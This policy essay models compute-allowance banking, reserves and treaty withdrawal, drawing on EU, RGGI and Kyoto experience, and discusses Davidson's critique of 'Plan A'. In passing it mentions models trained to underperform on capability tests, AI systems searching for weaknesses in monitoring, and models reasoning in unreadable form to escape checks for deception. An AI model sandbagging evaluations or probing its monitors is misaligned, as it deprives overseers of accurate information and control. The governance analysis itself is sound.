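Suppose the compute regulator copies the EU's 24% rate when the four developers have banked allowances for 12×10^27 operations. It withholds 2.88×10^27, so the next issue falls from 8×10^27 to 5.12×10^27. The developers keep their banked allowances, so the most they could use that year falls only from 20×10^27 to about 17×10^27. Even if the regulator issued no new allowances, the developers could still use 12×10^27, one and a half times the normal cap.

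On the EU's timetable, the reserve would also act too late. If the regulator counted the bank on 31 December and developer A began its burst the next day, the run would finish in mid-October. The regulator would have started withholding allowances less than seven weeks earlier.

The reserve shrinks a surplus over several years, as long as developers aren't still adding to it. If they use 8×10^27 operations a year, the bank falls from 12×10^27 to 5.3×10^27 in three years. If they use only 4×10^27 a year, they save more than the regulator withholds, and the bank keeps growing.

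A's largest run without buying allowances depends on when the reserve starts and on whether A's competitors are saving too (in units of 10^27 operations):

| | All four developers save | Only A saves |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 5 | 5 |
| Reserve starts in the fourth year | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Reserve operates from the first year | 3.8 | 4.7 |

The reserve hardly affects A if nobody else is saving, because the regulator spreads the cut across all four developers. It can even increase A's advantage if it starts in the fourth year, when the allowances A saved cause each competitor's allocation to drop to 1.82×10^27. A's run is then 2.65 times as large as a competitor's ordinary run, compared with 2.5 times without a reserve.

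The regulator could instead reduce each developer's allocation according to that developer's own bank. From the first year on, this would limit A's run to 3.8×10^27 whatever its competitors did. A might then pay another company to hold allowances for it, so the regulator would have to count those as A's.

Releases are a bigger problem than withholding. If several developers use all their banked allowances on very large runs, the bank will be nearly empty the following year. An EU-style reserve would then release extra allowances, about 0.7×10^27 operations' worth if the release were the same share of the market as the EU's 100 million allowances. This would reward developers for the dangerous runs the regulator was trying to prevent. The regulator could cancel all the allowances it withholds and never release any, but then the reserve couldn't help in an ordinary shortage.

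RGGI has used a simpler method, with no thresholds or yearly formula. Its states counted the allowances that companies had saved by the end of 2020 and reduced the caps for 2021 to 2025 by the same total, about 95 million. If developers had saved 12×10^27 and a compute regulator spread an equal reduction over five years, it would issue 5.6×10^27 a year. Developers could still use 17.6×10^27 in the first year, by combining their savings with that year's allowances, so this wouldn't stop a burst either.

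### What a compute reserve could respond to

A compute regulator could base its supply adjustments on something other than the number of banked allowances, but developers would still try to predict the next cut. If they expected fewer new allowances, they would save the ones they had. They would rush to use them only if they expected the regulator to reduce how much compute a saved allowance covers or to restrict large runs.

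The regulator can read the size of the bank from its own register, and the total is hard to manipulate. If A sells allowances before the count, they are still in the bank, in another holder's account. If A uses them on worthless computing, it pays the whole cost and gets only a quarter of the benefit. A count of each developer's bank is easier to manipulate, because A could sell its allowances on 30 December and buy them back on 2 January. The regulator could prevent this by using each developer's average holdings over the year.

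The price of allowances changes as soon as expectations do, so it gives an earlier warning than a yearly count of banked allowances. But in a market with four developers, two of them could report a false price and settle the difference through a chip rental contract. Auction prices are harder to fake. The price can also lead the regulator to do the wrong thing. When A saves allowances for a burst, this makes allowances scarcer and raises the price. A price-triggered reserve would then release more allowances, whereas a reserve based on the bank would withhold some. If developers expected the regulator to withhold allowances when they were cheap, they would buy early, and the price might rise enough that the regulator never had to withhold any.

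The number of installed chips determines how quickly developers could use the bank. The four developers' 2 million chips could use all 12×10^27 saved operations in 174 days, but with a quarter as many chips they would need nearly two years. A regulator could therefore withhold more allowances when developers had more chips. It could count the chips in data centres and check the numbers against manufacturers' sales and the data centres' electricity use. Developers might lower their counts by keeping chips in warehouses, placing them with foreign subsidiaries or renting them when needed. If owning more chips meant getting fewer allowances, developers would also put off installing them, which a government trying to slow AI development might welcome. But if the regulator gave larger future allocations to companies that owned more chips on a certain date, developers would rush to buy chips before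 then.

Progress in training methods is much harder to measure. Suppose the regulator reduces the cap every year to hold effective compute constant. If methods become three times as efficient, the cap falls from 8×10^27 to 2.7×10^27. With Epoch AI's range of twofold to sixfold, the new cap could be anywhere from 1.3×10^27 to 4×10^27, and with the much wider range that Ho and colleagues found, from no improvement to 50-fold, anywhere from 0.16×10^27 to 8×10^27. Developers would argue for the lowest estimate of progress, and could make progress look slower by publishing less and keeping their best models to themselves.

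A cap that falls this fast also makes saving far more attractive. If A saves half its allocation for three years while the cap falls by two thirds each year, it will have 1.4×10^27 operations saved by the fourth year, when its new allocation is only 0.07×10^27. A could then use about 20 times its yearly allocation in a single year, compared with 2.5 times under a constant cap. Cutting the cap to keep up with better methods is therefore dangerous unless the regulator shrinks banked allowances at the same rate.

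Tests of what models can do are the most direct evidence of danger. Independent evaluators could check, for example, whether a model can break into computer networks or do AI research without help. But a developer might submit a weaker version, train the model to do badly on the tests or delay testing until its next run was over. A also learns its own results before the regulator does, so it could rush to start a large run before reporting a worrying result that would restrict such runs.

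Experts may also disagree about what a test result means. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay about the AI Futures Project's plan, compares this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. The essay raises the question of how well deterrence would work if the only warning were a consensus among experts known for disagreeing.

The best way to detect a possible burst is probably to look at each developer's banked allowances together with the chips it can use. Test results are a better reason to stop a particular run than to adjust everyone's allowances, because the danger comes from one model and the other three developers may have done nothing wrong.

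### Fixed rules and discretion

With a fixed formula, developers can work out in advance how many allowances the regulator will issue, and they have no official to lobby about next year's number. They can also plan around the formula. Under the EU's timetable, A would know in January that its savings would not cause the regulator to withhold any extra allowances before September.

The EU's experience also shows that lawmakers can change a reserve's formula. The cancellation threshold originally depended on the number of allowances auctioned the previous year. Lawmakers fixed it at 400 million from 2024 so that companies could predict the size of the reserve. Less than three years later, they agreed to raise it to 700 million. Companies that had saved allowances because they expected more cancellation, and so a higher price, now have less to gain.

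Lawmakers could not change the formula quickly either. Nearly eight months passed between the Commission's proposal and Parliament's vote, even though the proposal made only a limited change to a single rule. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, their efficiency doubles in that time.

A regulator with discretion could act within weeks. It could consider A's banked allowances, chip purchases and test results together, and ask A what it was planning. But developers would lobby the regulator constantly, and its officials might be reluctant to restrict their own country's leading company. Every hint about its intentions would also affect the allowance price, and a hint that it might freeze banked allowances would start a rush to use them.

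Plan A would leave even larger decisions to discretion. The essay's main criticism is that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor compute, and how the United States and China could destroy each other's compute, but hardly explains how governments would decide what to permit. In the *AI 2040* scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators disagree. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

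The critic argues that an agreement should narrow what countries have to bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes is meant to do. Without such a procedure, governments might refuse to give a rival that much power over their economies. A country that depended less on AI chips could even gain by having everyone's chips destroyed. But it would be hard to agree on a procedure, because neither country would want other governments to cast the deciding vote.

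A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. In the project's view, research transparency and mutual vulnerability would be a big improvement even if governments handled each dispute as it arose. That may be true for unexpected discoveries, which no formula could anticipate, but it is less convincing for routine decisions about allowances. Countries could agree on a formula for those in advance and save their bargaining for harder cases.

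A compute regulator could combine a formula with limited discretion. The formula would set each year's issue, and the regulator could withhold up to another quarter of it (at most 2×10^27 operations in the example market) for ninety days if it published its reasons. Releasing extra allowances would require a new law, because a regulator that withholds too many can issue them later but may be unable to undo the effects of releasing too many. A low limit on withholding would make it harder for one country to use the power against another.

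To stop A's burst, however, the regulator would need the power to suspend the use of banked allowances, even for runs already under way. The suspension would have to take effect as soon as the regulator announced it, or A would use the notice period to train.

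## Unused allowances and stockpiled chips under an international treaty

Unlike a company bound by its own country's law, a country bound by a treaty can choose to leave it. If countries held the compute allowances, one that left would have no further use for those it had saved, because nobody could make it surrender any, but its chips would work as well as before.

### The Kyoto surplus

The best record of what countries do with spare allowances comes from the Kyoto Protocol. It gave each country with a target a fixed number of one-tonne allowances for its emissions from 2008 to 2012. Countries could carry all their unused allowances into a second period, from 2013 to 2020.

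At the end of the Kyoto Protocol's first period, countries had about 13 billion unused allowances. *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (Kollmuss, 2013) lists 5.8 billion for Russia, 2.6 billion for Ukraine, 0.8 billion for Poland and 0.7 billion for Romania. The 13 billion total was almost three times the EU's annual emissions, according to Climate Action Network's *CAN Position* (2012).

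Most of this surplus didn't come from climate policy. In 1997, negotiators set the targets relative to 1990 emissions, although emissions in Russia, Ukraine and most of eastern Europe had already fallen steeply. Critics called the resulting allowances "hot air". The economic crisis later added to the surplus by cutting emissions in western Europe.

Point Carbon (2012) estimated demand for the spare allowances at 11.5 million, less than a thousandth of the supply. Canada was about 490 million allowances short, judging by the difference between Point Carbon's totals with and without it, but its withdrawal took effect in December 2012, two weeks before the period ended.

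When governments wrote the original rules, they worried more about overselling. A country could sell allowances it needed, then miss its target or leave the treaty, while the buyers kept using the allowances. Kyoto therefore required each country to keep a minimum number of allowances in its account, called the commitment period reserve. This was either 90% of its five-year allocation or five times its latest annual emissions, whichever was lower.

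Suppose a country receives 500 allowances for five years. If it emits 95 tonnes a year, it must keep 450 allowances and can sell 50. If it emits 60 tonnes a year, it must keep 300 and can sell 200. The rule let countries sell a real surplus, so it did little to limit hot air.

A compute treaty would need a similar reserve. Suppose the four participants in the example market are states, each with allowances for 10×10^27 operations over five years. Without a reserve, state A could sell all 10,000 of its allowances for $20 billion, leave the treaty and keep computing. The other three could then use the entire cap, and A's 500,000 chips could add 6.3×10^27 operations a year beyond it. Under a reserve rule like Kyoto's, A could sell only 1,000 allowances if it had been using its full allocation each year.

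### What governments agreed at Doha

If countries had used all their surplus allowances, they could have met Kyoto-style targets until 2026 without cutting emissions further, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Doha on AAUs*. African countries, small island states and Brazil wanted strict limits on carrying allowances over. The EU could not agree on a position for three years, mainly because Poland opposed any change.

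At a conference in Doha in December 2012, governments reached a compromise. Countries could still carry over every unused allowance, but new rules restricted what they could do with them:

- A country could use its own old allowances without a numerical limit, but only for emissions above its new allocation.
- It could buy other countries' old allowances only up to 2% of its own first-period allocation.
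- A country without a target for the second period couldn't sell its old allowances to those that had one. This left Russia, which had refused a second target, with 5.8 billion allowances and no buyers.

Japan, Norway, Australia and several others also declared that they wouldn't buy any old allowances.

The Doha Amendment dealt with new hot air by cancelling any part of a country's allocation for 2013 to 2020 that exceeded eight times its average annual emissions in 2008 to 2010. Ukraine, for example, had been emitting 390 million tonnes a year but had proposed a target that would have given it 706 million allowances a year. In the projections that Kollmuss reports, the rule cancelled 3.6 billion allowances. It turned an expected surplus of 2.7 billion in the second period into a shortage of 2.2 billion.

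The surplus from Kyoto's first period still weakened the second-period targets. Countries with those targets held 5.7 billion old allowances, more than twice the projected shortage. The EU had saved 2.9 billion and was projected to fall short by about 0.7 billion. Its own climate laws, which didn't accept old Kyoto allowances, limited its emissions more than the treaty did.

Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which accounted for nearly all the cancelled allowances, indicated they might not ratify the amendment. Ukraine had already rejected any limit on what it called its "legitimately acquired sovereign property". Most governments saw the allowances as a currency for meeting Kyoto targets, with no value outside the treaty. The amendment didn't enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it was meant to govern.

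The Doha rules wouldn't stop a state from using its saved allowances in a burst under a compute treaty, because they limit buying old allowances much more than they limit their use by the country that saved them. If state A had saved allowances for 3×10^27 operations and received another 2×10^27, it could put 5×10^27 into one run. It could also partly avoid the purchase limit through swaps. Kollmuss describes how a country that couldn't use its old allowances might swap them for another country's new ones, much as developer A could under flow control.

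Cutting allocations to match recent use would be worse for a compute treaty. A state that paused training to work on safety would receive fewer allowances afterwards, and if states knew in advance which years would count, they would compute as much as possible in those years. Doha's negotiators avoided the second problem by choosing years that had already passed.

### Leaving with the chips

Saved allowances give a country some reason to stay in a treaty, just as they give a company a reason to defend a cap. Ukraine could not have sold its 2.6 billion saved allowances if it had dropped out of the second period, but with so few buyers, that loss would have been small. State A's 3,000 saved allowances would be worth $6 billion at $2 million each, which is also small compared with the $500 billion that A might expect to gain from a lasting lead in AI.

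Arms control treaties have broken down over larger disputes. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text for Plan A, mentions two in *Introducing Plan A*. In 2023, amid tension over Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited Russian and American nuclear weapons. The treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted about two years.

The Kyoto Protocol required a year's notice of withdrawal, and a compute treaty could do the same. The notice would give other states time to respond, provided A obeyed the treaty until the notice ran out. If A broke the treaty, its chips could perform another 6.3×10^27 operations during that year.

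Long compliance periods make leaving the treaty more attractive. If states surrendered allowances only once every eight years, the length of Kyoto's second period, State A could run all its chips for two and a half years before it used up its 16×10^27 operations. It could then leave without surrendering any allowances. Annual surrender would at least let other states notice a default within about a year.

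### Davidson's criticism of Plan A

Plan A includes permits for building hardware and lets computing power grow while governments hold back improvements in methods. Tom Davidson criticised this combination in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published in July 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire outside its gates while filling its streets with dry wood.

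The fire is an intelligence explosion, the runaway in which AI systems speed up AI research. In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to prevent this. From 2030 to 2033 the world's stock of computing power grows about fivefold a year, and from 2034 it grows by a factor of between 1.3 and 2 a year. Davidson works out that it would be about a hundred times larger by the start of 2033 and another hundred times larger by 2040. (With the lowest and highest growth rates for the later years, the second multiple could be anywhere from about 20 to 300.)

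The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute grows tenfold n times, the speed-up is:

5^n

A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion that began when the deal broke down in 2033 would be 5², or 25, times faster. One that began in 2040 would be 5⁴, or about 600, times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without Plan A would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

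These figures depend heavily on the factor of five:

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 3-fold | 6 weeks | 4 to 5 days |
| 5-fold | 2 weeks | 14 hours |

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take the same time however much compute a company has. For example, more chips won't shorten a week-long wait for an experiment's results. If such steps make up two weeks of the year, the explosion would take about four weeks in 2033 and just over two weeks in 2040. That makes 14 hours look implausible, but two weeks would still give governments very little time to reach an agreement.

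Banned methods add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies publish their new methods, and the countries in the agreement decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned methods at once, on far more chips than it had in 2030. More companies and countries would also have enough hardware to start an intelligence explosion of their own. Each might fear that another was about to start one, and decide to go first.

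Whether this makes Plan A a bad choice depends on how dangerous AI development would be without it. Davidson argues that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, a faster one can't add much risk. But if a compute shortage would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, Plan A's extra chips could greatly raise that risk.

Plan A's delay could also be useful even if the deal later broke down. If researchers had used the time to learn how to control AI systems, a fast intelligence explosion in 2040 could be safer than a slow one in 2030. The benefit would be smallest if the deal collapsed early, when hardware had already grown a hundredfold but researchers had had only three years to work on safety. One member of the AI Futures Project puts the chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken in its first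 ten years at about 50%.

### The threat to destroy data centres

The plan's answer to this problem is called mutually assured compute destruction, and AI Futures Project material presents it as a deliberate part of the plan. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If China found that the United States had broken the agreement, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China's.

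Davidson doubts that countries would detect a violation quickly enough. If an intelligence explosion lasted two weeks, a delay of several days could let the cheating country finish it, or copy its models and methods to a safe place before losing its chips. It could also use millions of AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Destroying the data centres could take too long as well, since the country might have disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to defend them.

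A third power makes the arrangement more complicated. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centres near the United States and others near China. The United States could then destroy only some of Europe's chips and would have to trust China to destroy the rest.

He mainly doubts that a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, each side avoids attacking because the other would retaliate. By the same logic, China would avoid destroying American data centres because it would lose its own, so the United States could cheat and expect China to do nothing.

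China would also end up further behind. In the scenario's figures for 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%. Each country keeps some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, and the sizes of these stocks are proportional to the countries' shares before the deal, which were 8% for China and 80% for the United States. After the destruction, China would therefore have a tenth as much compute as the United States, down from more than half.

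The damage would extend far beyond AI. A country could soon replace its chips if it kept its chip factories, and could soon rebuild the factories if it kept its robots, so its rival would have to destroy the factories and robots too. By then, these robots and automated factories would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia's lobbying was enough to get the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

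He suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies before anyone could intervene. Governments that had signed the treaty because they didn't trust AI systems enough would also have to let AI systems make an enormous decision.

### Slow software instead of more chips

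Davidson would rather start with the reverse of Plan A. Governments would ban new AI chips and chip factories and let methods improve slowly. If the agreement collapsed, countries would start racing with roughly the hardware they had when it began.

The main argument for more hardware is that it lets developers choose safer designs. Many current models reason in written text, which people can read and check for signs of deception. A model that reasoned only in internal numbers, called neuralese, might be more efficient, but nobody could follow its reasoning directly. Suppose, for illustration, that the readable model needs ten times as much compute for the same work. Developers using it could do only a tenth as much work as before with the same number of chips, but ten times as much with a hundred times as many chips.

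Hardware is also easier to control than methods. Inspectors can count chips, but methods leak, and every improvement helps a hidden project that has few chips. Davidson suggests improving security and favoring methods that work only at very large scale or only on chips a hidden project wouldn't have. He also argues that developers will eventually have to learn to make less readable systems safe anyway, and could do so with help from modest AI systems that people can still check.

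He argues for starting with software because governments could change their minds later. If they found they needed more hardware to use safer designs, they could build it, though that would take time. But if they had already built a hundred times as many chips and then found they couldn't monitor them, they would have to persuade everyone to destroy very valuable property.

This argument leaves out how hard it is to reverse progress in software. Governments can dismantle a chip factory, at great cost, but they can't make researchers forget a method or recover every copy of a stolen one. Starting with software keeps the option to build hardware but gives up some of the ability to keep methods secret. Davidson himself isn't sure which approach is safer, and he supports Plan A's general aim. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the people who wrote the plan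 give something like it only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

### Permission and ability

Stockpiled chips resemble banked allowances in some ways. Both let their holder do much more computing later than the rules would normally allow, and both become more powerful as methods improve. Both can also tempt a country to act first if it thinks its rivals are about to use theirs.

But a banked operation allowance only gives its owner legal permission for a burst, and the owner still needs chips to run it. A country with stockpiled chips can run the burst without permission once it has left the treaty. A regulator can cancel an allowance by editing a register, but someone has to find a chip to disable it. The chips in Plan A would also do permitted work every day until the deal broke down, so other countries would not see the unusual restraint that they would see during state A's three years of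 saving.

The table shows the largest run state A could finish in one year under different combinations of rules, if it had saved allowances for 3×10^27 operations and received another 2×10^27. It assumes that A doesn't buy allowances or rent chips, and that methods don't improve.

| Limit on operations | A's chips | Largest run under the treaty (×10^27) | Largest run after leaving (×10^27) |
|---|---|---|---|
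| Annual cap, unlimited banking | 500,000 | 5 | 6.3 |
| Annual cap, allowances expire each year | 500,000 | 2 | 6.3 |
| Annual cap, unlimited banking, per-run limit of 10^27 | 500,000 | 1 | 6.3 |
| Annual cap, unlimited banking | 160,000 | 2 | 2 |
| None | 50 million | 630 | 630 |
| Per-run limit of 10^27 | 50 million | 1 | 630 |

With 500,000 chips, stricter rules on allowances reduce A's largest run while it obeys the treaty but make no difference after it leaves. If A has only the 160,000 chips it needs to use its annual allocation, neither banking nor leaving increases its largest run. Hardware limits alone are weaker if they let the stock grow. After a hundredfold increase to 50 million chips, A could do a very large run without breaking any rule, unless the treaty also limited what it trained. Plan A would control both what data centres train and how many chips countries build, so it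 is closest to the last row, where A is limited to a run of 10^27 operations while it obeys but could do one 630 times as large if it stopped obeying.

A treaty that combined a per-run limit with a small, fixed stock of chips would restrict A both before and after it left. The protection would still weaken as methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, A's 160,000 chips could do as much after three years as 4.3 million can today. The protection would also end sooner if A had kept its own chip factories, because it could start making chips as soon as it left.
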